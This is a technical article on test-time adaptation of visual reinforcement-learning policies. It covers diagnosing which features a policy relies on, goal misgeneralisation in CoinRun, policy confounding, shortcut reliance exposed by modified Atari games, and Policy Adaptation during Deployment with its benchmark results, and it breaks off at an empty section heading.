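# Adapting a visual control policy after deployment by changing which features it relies on

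## The problem and what a deployed policy can learn from

A visual control policy is a learned function that maps camera images to actions, such as torques at a robot's joints or button presses in a game. Engineers train it in one setting, the source environment, and deploy it in another, the target environment, where the lighting, background or camera may differ. Policies often fail in the target environment even though the task is the same. Test-time adaptation is the attempt to fix these failures using information that arrives after deployment, by changing either the policy or its input images.

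A common test case is the walker, a simulated two-legged figure that earns reward for walking forward. Its policy receives only rendered images of the scene. Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*, trained such a policy against a plain background with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to collect reward). Its return, the sum of rewards over an episode, averaged 847 out of a possible 1,000. The average fell to 616 with a video playing behind the figure and to 414 with randomised colours, although the walker's body, the ground and the reward stayed the same. Hansen and Wang (2020), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, replaced the entire background with video, and a similar policy scored 56. That is lower than the 235 that Hansen, Jangir and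 colleagues recorded for a policy with no camera, which acted only on its own previous actions.

A policy of this kind has two parts. An encoder, π_e, turns the image observation o into a vector of numbers, the latent features, and a policy head, π_a, turns those features into an action:

π(o) = π_a(π_e(o))

In the walker policy of Hansen and colleagues, the encoder is a stack of eight convolutional layers that compress three consecutive video frames, and the head is a smaller network on top. Where to split the policy into encoder and head is a design choice, but the split makes the policy easier to repair because the head receives the image only through the encoder. If an engineer can get the encoder to output the same features for a walker in front of a video as it did for that pose in front of a plain background, the head will choose the same action as before and needs no retraining. *Invariance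 Through Latent Alignment* (Yoneda, Yang and colleagues, 2021) relies on this by freezing the head and adapting only the encoder.

### Relevant features and used features

A feature of the observation is task-relevant if changing it alone changes which action is best. The angle of the walker's knee is task-relevant. The picture behind the walker is a distractor, meaning something visible that has no bearing on the best action. A policy uses a feature if changing that feature alone changes the policy's action. Relevance depends on the task rather than the trained network, and training does not guarantee that the policy uses all the relevant features and no others. On this view, a policy fails after deployment because it uses something irrelevant or ignores something relevant.

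A policy can use a feature in this sense without ever having learned anything about it. Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Distracting Control Suite* that the standard walker task has a constant camera, constant light and a static background, so every change in the image comes from a change in something task-relevant. Training therefore never penalises sensitivity to the background, and the encoder's response to a new one is more or less an accident.

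In other cases the policy did learn to rely on the wrong features. Hansen and Wang found that their baseline policies tended to use visual features such as shadows, which may correlate with reward in the source environment and may be missing in the target. A shadow carries information about the walker's pose, so it is useful in the source environment. It is still a distractor, because removing it while the pose stays the same doesn't change the best action.

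Vision-language-action models (VLAs), large pretrained policies that take images and a written instruction and output robot actions, can have the opposite mismatch, in which the policy barely uses a relevant input. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, gave one VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, a blank instruction, and its success rate hardly changed on one set of object-handling tasks. They then changed the instruction and the goal from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, another object in the same scene. Success dropped nearly to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. Barely using the instruction had not hurt the model's performance on the original tasks, so a high score in the source environment cannot rule out a mismatch.

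### Three kinds of shift

In the simplest kind of shift, distractors change while the task stays the same, as when the walker is shown in front of a video. The best action for each pose hasn't changed, so the right fix is to make the policy insensitive to the new background.

A different problem arises when two features that always coincided in training no longer do. CoinRun is a platform game in which the player must reach a coin. In the version that *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the experimenters moved it elsewhere, the policy generally ran past it to the end. Going to the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward on every training level, so the policy could not have learned from the training data which goal was intended.

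The physics can also change. In *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) used CartPole, where a policy pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, and varied the cart's mass and the strength of gravity, so the same image may call for a different push. In a later task, they added friction that varied along the track and drew the segments in different colours. Track colour would be irrelevant in the original game but mattered in this task, so a method that had learned to discard it would have lost information it needed.

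Statisticians distinguish covariate shift, where the inputs change but the right output for a given input does not, from concept shift, where the right output for the same input changes. In *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, a survey of more than 400 papers, Xiao and Snoek (2024) report that the large majority of test-time adaptation methods deal with covariate shift. The video background is a covariate shift, but the heavier cart is not. The moved coin is technically a covariate shift, since the right action for any given image is unchanged, but it is much harder to adapt to than the video background because training never established what the right action was.

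Outside simulation, visual and physical changes can occur together. Hansen and colleagues trained a policy in simulation to push a cube, then ran it on a real robot arm. It succeeded in 88% of attempts, but only 60% on a patterned tablecloth. The cloth was visually distracting and also greatly increased friction, so we can't tell from the success rate alone how much of the drop each caused.

### What is available after deployment

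The repair methods a policy can use depend on the signals it can learn from in its new environment. The signals below are ordered roughly from least to most informative.

A deployed policy always has access to its observations and its own actions, and it can store them. In the setting Yoneda and colleagues define, the policy has only this data, with no reward, no access to the true state of the world, and no matched pairs of images from the two environments. In exchange, they have to assume that the task and the dynamics are unchanged. Unlabelled data can still resolve some ambiguities. Zhang (2020), in *Adapting on the fly to test time distribution shift*, gives the example of a handwritten character that could be a looped "2" or an "a". If the same writer's other 2s have no loops, it is probably an "a". But unlabelled data cannot resolve the CoinRun case, because a run to the coin and a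 run to the wall both produce ordinary footage, and no amount of footage shows which one the designer wanted.

An instruction such as "collect the coin" names the relevant object directly and takes almost no effort to provide. However, it does not specify how to move, and it helps only if some part of the system connects the words to the right pixels and acts on them. The blank-instruction test shows that we cannot assume this happens.

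A success signal is a single yes or no at the end of an attempt, while a reward is a number at every step. Both measure what the engineer cares about. Rewards are readily available in a simulator, which has the position of every object, but Hansen and colleagues note that after deployment they are often impractical and may take substantial engineering. Even with rewards, a policy can need many episodes to improve. Under randomised colours, a walker policy's return was 406 before fine-tuning with rewards, 395 after one episode of data, 489 after ten and 561 after a hundred.

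When rewards are available, they can resolve ambiguity that images leave. *Self-Consistent Model-based Adaptation for Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Ying and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to translate cluttered images into clean ones. The paper shows that different ways of cluttering a scene can produce the same distribution of images, in which case images alone cannot identify the right translation. Rewards can distinguish some of these cases. On the walker with its whole background replaced, the method scored 722 with rewards and 129 without.

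A human demonstration provides the most information per attempt. A person performs the task in the target environment, perhaps by steering the robot, and the recording pairs each image with an action that works there. However, the recording doesn't show which features of the scene the person was responding to, and rewards from thousands of episodes may well provide more information than one demonstration.

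The idea of learning from the first of these signals came from image classification. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019, presented at ICML 2020), Sun, Wang and colleagues built a classifier with a shared feature extractor and two branches. One branch classifies the object. The other predicts whether a copy of the image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, a task that needs no human labelling. Training uses both branches. At test time, the network takes a few gradient steps on the rotation task to adjust the shared extractor to a single unlabelled image, then classifies the object. An online version keeps the adjustments from one image to the next. On ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs, the online version more than tripled accuracy on many types of corruption and lost 0.1% on clean images. Within a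 year, Hansen and colleagues applied the method to control policies, where the shared extractor corresponds to the encoder and the stream of test images depends on the policy's own actions.

### The test environments

Most results on continuous control come from DMControl, the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated tasks that includes a walker, a cart that must swing up a pole and a cup that must catch a ball on a string. Returns run from 0 to 1,000. Hansen and Wang built the DMControl Generalization Benchmark on top of it. Policies train in one fixed scene. The color_easy and color_hard test sets randomise the colours of the background, the floor and the agent. In video_easy a video replaces only the sky, and in video_hard it replaces the whole background. The policy that scored 56 on the walker in video_hard had scored 606 in video_easy, so a claim of robustness to "video backgrounds"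 is hard to interpret without knowing which set was used. Zhou and colleagues also test with a moving camera, and with a random quarter of each image masked out.

The Distracting Control Suite also extends DMControl without changing its physics. Stone and colleagues vary object colours, video backgrounds and camera pose, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and either hold the distraction constant within an episode or let it drift. The best policies trained on clean scenes lost half their score at 0.6 on the colour scale but at only 0.2 on the camera scale, where the camera is at most 18 degrees off in each angle and between 0.9 and 1.3 times its usual distance away. New backgrounds also halved the score when blended in at a weight below 0.1. Combining distractions lowered scores more than expected from their separate effects.

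Three environments come from games. CRLMaze is a 3D maze built on Doom, in which the agent collects green columns and avoids lanterns. Its test versions change the lighting or the textures of the walls, floor or ceiling. In tests by Hansen and colleagues, a standard policy averaged 371 in its training maze and −380 with new wall textures. CoinRun generates its levels from random seeds, and in the version introduced by *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the agent is rewarded only for the coin. Experimenters can change the colours and obstacles or move the coin. Yang and colleagues instead go from easy levels to harder ones with enemies that were not in the training levels. They also use Atari console games, which have built-in modes and difficulty settings, and treat a switch between settings as the shift.

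LIBERO is a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm with written instructions. It has four suites, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, and the score is the percentage of successful attempts. Leading policies already score close to the maximum, so Fei and colleagues made LIBERO-Plus, which perturbs the same tasks along seven factors. The table gives the number of variants per factor, as *DIVA* (2026) lists them, and the success rate that Fei and colleagues measured for OpenVLA-OFT. On the unperturbed tasks, OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.1%.

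| Factor | What changes | Variants | OpenVLA-OFT success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | Position, orientation or field of view | 1,599 | 59.7 |
| Robot initial state | Starting pose of the arm | 1,550 | 37.2 |
| Language | Wording of the instruction, same task | 1,537 | 81.5 |
| Light | Intensity, direction, colour, shadows | 1,142 | 85.8 |
| Background | Textures of the table and scene | 1,076 | 92.4 |
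| Sensor noise | Blur and other image degradation | 1,601 | 76.7 |
| Object layout | Extra objects, or a displaced target | 1,525 | 77.1 |

Policies from 2026 do better overall, but camera changes remain a weak point. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a policy that scores 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% across all 10,030 variants, with 94.92% under lighting changes and 65.67% under camera viewpoint changes. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) scores 96.2% when the arm starts in a new pose and 60.9% when the camera moves. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), changes in lighting, background and sensor noise each lower success by less than two points, while a changed camera pose lowers it to 9.8%.

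Readers should judge a claimed repair on LIBERO-Plus factor by factor, because the total score mixes different problems. New table textures are distractors, whereas a displaced target or a new starting pose changes what the arm has to do. The official protocol is also zero-shot, meaning the policy is deployed without adaptation. *DIVA* explains that the policy trains only on standard LIBERO demonstrations and receives no perturbed data. A method that adapts on the perturbed scenes uses information that was unavailable to the policies behind the published scores, so the fair comparison is with the same policy before adaptation.

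## Diagnosing which features the policy relies on

The right repair depends on why the policy failed, which a drop in return doesn't show. An engineer can narrow down the cause in four steps.

1. Confirm that return fell. Run the unchanged policy for many episodes in both environments. Also score a trivial policy, such as one that always moves right, in the target environment, because some of the remaining return may take no skill to earn.
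2. Change one feature at a time. Start from a scene the policy handles well and change only the background, the light or the position of one object. If the policy receives several consecutive frames, make the change in all of them, since a change in one frame looks like motion.
3. Compare the actions. Give the policy the original image o and the altered image o′, and measure how far π(o′) is from π(o). Repeat this over many scenes, because a policy may use a feature only in some situations.
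4. Assign the failure to a kind of shift. If a change in a distractor alters the action, the new distractors are a likely cause. If the action follows the wrong one of two features that always agreed in training, the shift has separated them. If the policy picks the same actions as before and they no longer work, suspect the physics.

The same steps help when several things change at once, as with the patterned tablecloth that also increased friction. An engineer could keep the arm and the cube in the same positions, photograph them on each cloth, and compare the policy's actions for the two photographs. If the actions match, friction is the more likely cause of the problem.

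It is harder to change one feature without producing a scene that could never occur. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, offer a rule for states that consist of a short list of numbers. To alter entry i of state s_t, they copy that entry from the recorded state s_k that maximises

‖s_t^i − s_k^i‖² / Σ ‖s_t^¬i − s_k^¬i‖²

where ¬i stands for all the other entries. The rule favours a state that differs a lot in entry i and little elsewhere. They used the altered states as training data, but the same pairs could serve for diagnosis. The swap sometimes breaks a real causal link between entries, and they tried it only on low-dimensional states. For images from a simulator, the equivalent is to edit the state and render it again.

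Their experiments also show why an engineer should distinguish distractors from relevant features that only happened to correlate. In four driving and robot-arm tasks, a distractor correlated with a relevant feature during training, such as daylight with heavy traffic. In four others, two relevant features correlated, such as the positions of a door and its handle. When the correlations changed, soft actor-critic kept 16% to 63% of its original reward on the distractor tasks and 8% to 81% on the others. A penalty that encourages the network to use fewer inputs made it more robust to distractors but did not help when both features were relevant.

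### Two features that always agree

A small example shows how a policy can look perfect in training and still rely on the wrong feature. A player stands in a corridor with a coin and an exit. Let x1 be the coin's position relative to the player, from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right), and let x2 be the exit's position. The policy computes

a = w1·x1 + w2·x2, with w1 + w2 = 1

and moves right if a is positive and left if it is negative. In training the coin always lies at the exit, so x1 = x2 = x and a = (w1 + w2)·x = x, whatever the individual weights are. Policy A has weights (0.9, 0.1) and mostly follows the coin. Policy B has weights (0.1, 0.9) and mostly follows the exit.

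| Situation | x1 (coin) | x2 (exit) | Action of A | Action of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| After the coin moves | −1 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

When the coin and the exit are on opposite sides, the two policies walk in opposite directions. The gap between their actions is the difference in their w1 values multiplied by (x1 − x2), and x1 equals x2 throughout training.

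The one-feature test recovers the weights. Moving only the coin from 1 to −1, starting at (1, 1), changes A's action by 1.8 and B's by 0.2. Dividing these changes by the distance of 2 gives w1 = 0.9 for A and w1 = 0.1 for B.

This shows the engineer which features the policy uses, but not which ones it should use. Here, as in CoinRun, unlabelled observations can't determine that. A designer who wants the player to reach the coin and one who wants it to reach the exit would collect the same list of pairs, such as (−1, 1), so a method that receives only the list must give both the same weights and fail at least one of them. The correct action for one such pair would determine the weights. If the correct action at (−1, 1) is −1, then −w1 + w2 = −1, and together with w1 + w2 = 1 this gives w1 = 1 and w2 = 0.

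In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give a similar example with three features. An assistant infers from a traveller's past bookings how much she cares about cost, stops and night flights. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 explain the same bookings equally well, but an assistant with those weights books expensive night flights. They point out that the solution training finds depends on the learning algorithm's built-in biases and on chance, including the network's random starting values.

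### Goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun

The same problem arises in CoinRun, with a trained network in place of two weights. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. When they moved the coin from the right-hand end to a random place on new levels, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles but got the coin only when they happened to run into it. This kind of failure, in which a policy keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal, is called goal misgeneralisation.

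The success rate alone can hide the problem. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the test on 50,000 levels, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A trivial policy that cycled at random through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. They think the difference may come from the trained agent's ability to avoid monsters and lava. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it. (Their scoring differs from that of Koch and colleagues, so the two papers' rates are not interchangeable. They also built an agent, ACE, that generates alternative goals for a person to choose between.)

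Shah and colleagues replicated the failure in 2022 with a different training algorithm and ten random seeds. As a control, they applied the one-feature test by making the coin invisible while leaving it in the game. The original agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, which is strong evidence that it collected coins only when it happened to run into them.

Both groups found that a little variety in the coin's position during training helps a lot. Koch and colleagues trained separate agents with the coin placed randomly in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of levels. The agents ran past the coin less often as that share rose, and 2% was enough to cut these failures to about a third. In the replication, agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere. However, the engineer has to know before training which features to separate,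 and Shah and colleagues consider this the main difficulty.

Koch and colleagues also examined the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimate, which was much higher near the end of the level. When they made the end wall permeable, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent walked through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to value reaching the wall, while the policy had learned to move right. The critic and policy share an encoder, so an engineer who inspects only the encoder or the critic can misjudge which features the policy relies on.

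Colour can mislead in the same way as position. In a maze experiment, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow gem, then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner but otherwise always went to the star, so it had learned to follow colour rather than shape.

### Cues that come from the policy's own habits

In CoinRun, the level designers created a misleading correlation by putting the coin and the wall together. A policy can also create one by always behaving in the same way. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*.

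Suau and colleagues' main example is a maze in which the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must later enter the goal of that colour. The reward is +1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong one, and −0.1 for every step. The agent can remember the signal, but it soon settles into one path for green and another for purple. Its position then reveals which signal it saw, so the network can stop storing the signal without losing reward. When Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which pushed the agent from one path onto the other, the trained agents could no longer choose the correct goal.

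They define the problem by comparing what the policy normally experiences with what happens when someone intervenes. Let L₈ be the agent's position after eight steps and R the reward under the best policy:

R(L₈ = green goal) = +1, but R(do(L₈ = green goal)) = ±1

The do() means that an experimenter places the agent at the green goal instead of waiting for it to walk there. An agent that walks there by habit has always seen a green signal, but one placed there may have seen either signal.

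With PPO, return in the icy maze rose early in training and then fell as the policy settled on its paths, so an earlier checkpoint may be better than the final one. DQN, which also learns from stored experience of its older policies, did well in both mazes when it stored 100,000 steps, but its performance in the icy maze declined when it stored only 10,000. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones prevented the decline in the icy maze, but random actions were not enough in a second environment, where the agent had to fetch a key before opening a door. These are small grid worlds, and Suau and colleagues leave open how common the problem is in realistic settings.

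Policy confounding makes the fourth diagnostic step harder. Ice matters mainly because it moves the agent somewhere unfamiliar, but an engineer might blame the changed physics and retrain the policy for slippery floors. To check, the engineer can remove the ice, show the agent a green signal and place it on the purple path. If it still goes to the wrong goal, the cause is its habit of choosing a goal based on its path instead of the signal. Footage of the policy's usual behaviour would never contain this situation.

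### What modified Atari games reveal

The one-feature test also works on full video games. The source code of Atari games is not public, but particular memory cells hold the position or colour of each object. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2024) overwrites those cells while the game runs. In Pong, for example, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so the opponent's position is a good guide to the ball's height. The modified version holds the opponent still whenever the ball moves towards the agent. The ball remains fully visible and is no harder to return.

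The table gives some of their average scores. The third column of scores comes from PPO agents that trained on the modified game.

| Game and change | PPO, original game | PPO, modified game | PPO, trained on modified game | People, original game | People, modified game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent holds still | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway, cars all one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
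| Freeway, cars all one speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

Agents trained on the modified Pong did slightly better than those trained on the original, so the game had not become harder for PPO. The drop to −12.6 therefore points to reliance on the opponent's paddle. In Kangaroo, agents trained without enemies also scored zero because they never came across a reward to learn from, so the original policy's score of zero is little evidence of which features it used. An engineer who sees a score collapse should check whether a newly trained policy can do the modified task at all.

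Importance maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a network's output, would not have revealed the policy's shortcut in Pong. They highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for a policy that plays properly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) argue that only altering the game can expose the shortcut, because a map shows which parts of the image affect the policy but not how the policy uses them.

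Their larger study compared agents with about 130 people on 15 games, each with one modification, usually a simplification. People's scores rose on 13 of the games. IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 games. The comparison somewhat favors people because they had 15 minutes on each modified game and could learn as they played, while the agents' weights were frozen.

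Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a list of objects and their properties instead of raw pixels. Colour changes had little effect on these agents, but most gameplay changes still caused large drops in performance. The list omits the background but includes the opponent's paddle, so the policy can still rely on the paddle.

### Detecting a shift automatically

All of these tests depend on somebody suspecting a problem. A deployed system can also monitor itself for problems by predicting its next observation and comparing the prediction with what it observes. Domberg and Schildbach (2026) do this in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, using the reinforcement learning algorithm DreamerV3. DreamerV3 learns a world model, a network that predicts future observations and rewards from past ones and the actions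 taken, and trains its policy largely on these predictions.

At each time t, the world model predicts the next n = 15 steps. The system later compares each predicted value x̂ with the measured value x:

error(t) = (1/n) Σ |x̂(t+i) − x(t+i)|, for i = 1 to n

The system averages the prediction error over all the observed variables and also computes the prediction error for reward. If either error moves more than three standard deviations from its running mean, the system starts fine-tuning the world model and the policy. It uses only data from after the change, since older data may reflect different physics. Fine-tuning stops when reward, the prediction errors and several training losses have settled.

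The method worked on three robots. Domberg and Schildbach weakened a random joint of the simulated walker, and it was walking again within 10,000 steps (about two minutes of simulated time), though it earned slightly less reward than before. A simulated four-legged robot with slowed motors in one leg took about four minutes on average to regain a stable gait, although in one run the training measures never settled and the system ended the attempt. A model car trained in simulation drove steadily on a real track after about eight minutes, but needed roughly 40,000 steps to match its reward in simulation.

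They then put socks on the car's rear wheels to reduce friction. Reward fell by about 20%, but the average observation error barely changed. Averaging probably hid a jump in the error for one variable, the car's turning speed. The reward error can detect such cases, but only if the robot still receives a reward after deployment.

These robots observed state variables, not camera images, and most of the changes were physical. With images, the size of the prediction error could be a poor guide to whether the best action has changed. A video playing behind the walker changes thousands of pixels without affecting the best action, while moving a coin changes few pixels but may reverse it. An alarm does not indicate which feature changed, whether the policy uses it or what the policy should do instead.

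A detector can largely miss the change that matters. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) took a CoinRun agent trained with the coin on the right and had it hand control to an expert policy whenever a detector fired. Detectors based on uncertainty in the agent's choice of action improved the score, but they fired mostly at the far wall, after the agent had passed the coin, and rarely at the coin itself. An anomaly detector, tried on the raw images and on the agent's latent features, beat the uncertainty measures but did no better than handing over control at random moments.

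To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more networks directly on the moved-coin levels to decide when the expert should take over. The network that received raw images called the expert in 11.4% of steps with a coin present and never without one. The network that received the agent's latent features called the expert less often with a coin present (6.1%) than without one (13.4%), and tended to call it near ledges. The researchers conclude that the latent features probably do not represent the coin at all.

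If the features from the network's second-to-last layer contain no information about the coin, adjusting only the layers after them could not make the agent head for it. The evidence that this information is missing is indirect, though, and earlier layers may still encode the coin. An engineer could check by training a small classifier to predict the coin's position from each layer in turn. If the position can be predicted from one layer but not the next, the repair has to include the layer where the information is lost.

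## Continuing self-supervised training in the new environment

A deployed policy usually gets no rewards, but it can record what it sees and does. Policy Adaptation during Deployment (PAD), which Hansen and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses these records to keep training the encoder. In the source environment, the policy learns its real task from rewards, along with an auxiliary task that needs no human labels, such as working out which action the robot has just taken. In the target environment, training continues on the auxiliary task alone.

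Continued self-supervised training helps only if the encoder changes that reduce auxiliary errors also tend to improve the policy's actions. In a 2021 article about the method, Hansen and colleagues explicitly assume that the gradients of the auxiliary and policy losses are sufficiently correlated. An engineer can't confirm this by watching the auxiliary loss after deployment, because that loss can fall while the policy gets worse.

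### How PAD works

PAD adds an auxiliary head, π_s, alongside the policy head, π_a. Both heads receive the same latent features from the encoder, π_e. The procedure has five steps.

1. In the source environment, train all three networks together by minimising J(θ_a, θ_e) + αL(θ_s, θ_e). Here θ_a, θ_e and θ_s are the weights of the three networks, J is the reinforcement learning loss (lower means more reward), L is the auxiliary loss, and α is a positive number that sets how much L counts.
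2. Deploy the policy and freeze the policy head.
3. At each time step, compute L on the latest data and take one gradient step, θ_e ← θ_e − η∇L, where η is the learning rate. Update the auxiliary head in the same way.
4. Pass the current image through the updated encoder and the frozen policy head to choose an action.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the episode ends.

Each update uses a batch of 32 randomly cropped copies of the latest observation, which worked better than a single copy. PAD does not store older observations, so it retains information from earlier steps only in the weights.

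For continuous control, the auxiliary head is an inverse dynamics model. It receives the features of two successive observations and predicts the action taken between them:

L = ‖a_t − π_s(π_e(o_t), π_e(o_{t+1}))‖²

The correct answer is always available because it is the action the robot sent to its motors. When actions come from a short list of options, as in a game, a classification loss replaces the squared error.

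With inverse dynamics, the encoder can't minimize its loss by mapping every image to the same vector, because identical features would contain no information about the action. If it were instead trained to predict the next features from the current ones and the action, it could reduce the loss to zero this way, since a constant vector is perfectly predictable, but the features would be useless for control.

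### Which errors the inverse dynamics loss can correct

An inverse dynamics model needs features that change with the robot's actions, such as the angle of the walker's knee. A video playing behind the walker changes regardless of what the walker does, so it doesn't help to predict the action. Hansen and colleagues therefore expected training on inverse dynamics to make policies less sensitive to clutter, and they tested this by placing coloured shapes around the cup that must catch a ball. Average return was 177 for ordinary soft actor-critic, 482 for a policy that had also trained on inverse dynamics, and 545 when that policy kept adapting. Some distractors do depend on the actions, however. The walker's shadow moves with its legs, so the loss doesn't train the encoder to ignore it.

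The same preference becomes a weakness when the task depends on something the robot does not control. Consider a game in which a paddle moves sideways to catch falling fruit. Let p be the paddle's position and f the fruit's, and let each action a move the paddle by a. The policy head moves the paddle by its estimate of f − p, and the auxiliary head predicts the action from the change in the estimate of p. Suppose a change in the scene distorts both estimates, so the encoder outputs cp + b for the paddle and df for the fruit. The auxiliary loss is then

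L = (a − ca)² = (1 − c)²a²

Gradient steps on L can move c back to 1, which corrects the scale of the paddle's position. But b and d do not appear in L, so these steps do not correct them. If c = d = 1 and b = 0.2, the paddle always stops 0.2 to one side of the fruit, even though the auxiliary loss is zero.

Even c may stay wrong if the auxiliary head is also learning. When c is 0.5, for instance, the head can reduce the loss by doubling its predictions while the encoder stays unchanged. This made little difference in the three tasks where Hansen and colleagues checked. With random colours, the walker scored 452 with the auxiliary head frozen and 468 with it updating.

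Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, proved a more general result. They call a set of features sufficient if it never merges two situations that differ in how much future reward an action can bring. Features that predict actions as well as possible can still be insufficient, even if they must also predict the immediate reward, because two situations may give the same reward now but require different actions.

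They then tried the paddle game with images. They trained an encoder on 50,000 random transitions using inverse dynamics, froze it, and trained a policy on its features. The policy learned slowly and reached a lower return than one whose encoder had learned to predict future features. A separate network could not accurately recover the fruit's position from the inverse dynamics features. Adding coloured circles to the background widened the performance gap. They worry that, in the real world, a car's encoder could omit the colour of a traffic light, which the car does not control.

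PAD is less prone to this problem during training than their encoder was, because J also trains PAD's encoder to track the fruit. After deployment, only L trains it. If the fruit changes colour and the encoder can no longer track it, inverse dynamics provides no direct signal for correcting the failure. Because the encoder uses many of the same weights for the paddle and the fruit, an update that improves one estimate may worsen the other.

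### What PAD achieved

Hansen and colleagues tested PAD in simulation, with 10 random seeds per task, and on a real robot arm. In the table, "joint training" means the policy trained on both losses and then stayed fixed, so the difference between the last two columns is the effect of adaptation.

| Task and change | Rewards only | Joint training | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walking, random colours (return) | 414 | 406 | 468 |
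| Walker walking, video background (return) | 616 | 694 | 717 |
| Real arm pushing a cube, patterned cloth (success) | 60% | 64% | 88% |
| Real arm pushing a cube, moving disco lights (success) | 60% | 72% | 84% |
| Simulated arm pushing a cube, changed physics (success) | 56% | 48% | 76% |

With a video background, PAD scored 101 points more than the policy trained only on rewards, but joint training accounts for 78 of those points. The remaining 23 are few compared with the variation between seeds, whose standard deviation was about 80. With random colours, joint training did nothing for the walker and adaptation added 62 points. Anyone judging a claimed repair should therefore ask for the score of the jointly trained policy without adaptation. (These videos left more of the original scene visible than later benchmarks do, and PAD fares much worse when the whole background changes.)

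On the patterned cloth, success rose from 64% to 88%, or from 16 to 22 of 25 attempts, which is a large effect in a small sample. Because the cloth also increased friction, the simulated arm is a useful check. There, the experimenters changed the cube's mass, size and friction, the arm's mounting position and the gripper's speed, and adaptation raised success from 48% to 76% over 50 configurations. This suggests that an encoder can partly compensate for new physics even though the policy head is frozen. Inverse dynamics provides a relevant signal, because a cube that barely moves after a hard push produces an error in the predicted action, but the success rates don't show how the encoder used that signal.

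PAD beat the fixed, jointly trained policy in 31 of 36 test environments: 19 of 22 in DMControl, all four in CRLMaze, five of six on the real robot, and three of four with altered physics. However, this total combines results from two auxiliary tasks, inverse dynamics for control and a different one for CRLMaze.

### The auxiliary task can decide the outcome

In CRLMaze, the Doom maze with green columns and lanterns, PAD used rotation prediction, the auxiliary task Sun and colleagues had used to adapt image classifiers. Hansen and colleagues also ran PAD in the maze with inverse dynamics for comparison.

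| Maze | Inverse dynamics, fixed | Inverse dynamics, adapting | Rotation, fixed | Rotation, adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 585 | −416 | 729 | 681 |
| New wall textures | −302 | −428 | −206 | −74 |
| New floor textures | −47 | −530 | −294 | −209 |
| New ceiling textures | 166 | −508 | 128 | 281 |
| New lighting | 239 | −460 | −84 | 312 |

Adapting with rotation prediction improved scores in every changed maze, but scores varied widely between seeds, and only the gain under new lighting was large compared with the uncertainty. Adapting with inverse dynamics lowered scores everywhere. If PAD's overall tally had used the inverse dynamics results for the maze, it would have been 27 of 36.

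In the first row, training on inverse dynamics ruined the policy even in the maze where the policy had originally trained. The textures had not changed there, so the updates themselves must have caused the collapse. Before deployment, an engineer can run the adaptation in the source environment, where rewards are still available, and reject any auxiliary task that lowers the return there.

Hansen and colleagues suggest that identifying which of a few discrete actions was taken is too easy to teach the encoder much, and that navigation requires understanding the scene, which predicting rotation encourages. The agent can probably also tell a left turn from a right turn by how the whole image shifts, without distinguishing a column from a lantern. Neither explanation fully accounts for such a severe collapse, since an easy task could have just produced small gradients.

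On DMControl with random colours, adapting with inverse dynamics improved the return in all nine tasks. A contrastive task, in which the encoder learns to match two crops of the same image, improved it in five. Rotation improved it in only four, so it is not better in general, and the walker's return fell from 335 to 330. Hansen and colleagues left automating the choice of auxiliary task to future work, so the engineer has to choose one from knowledge of the job.

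### Keeping updates and the risk of overfitting

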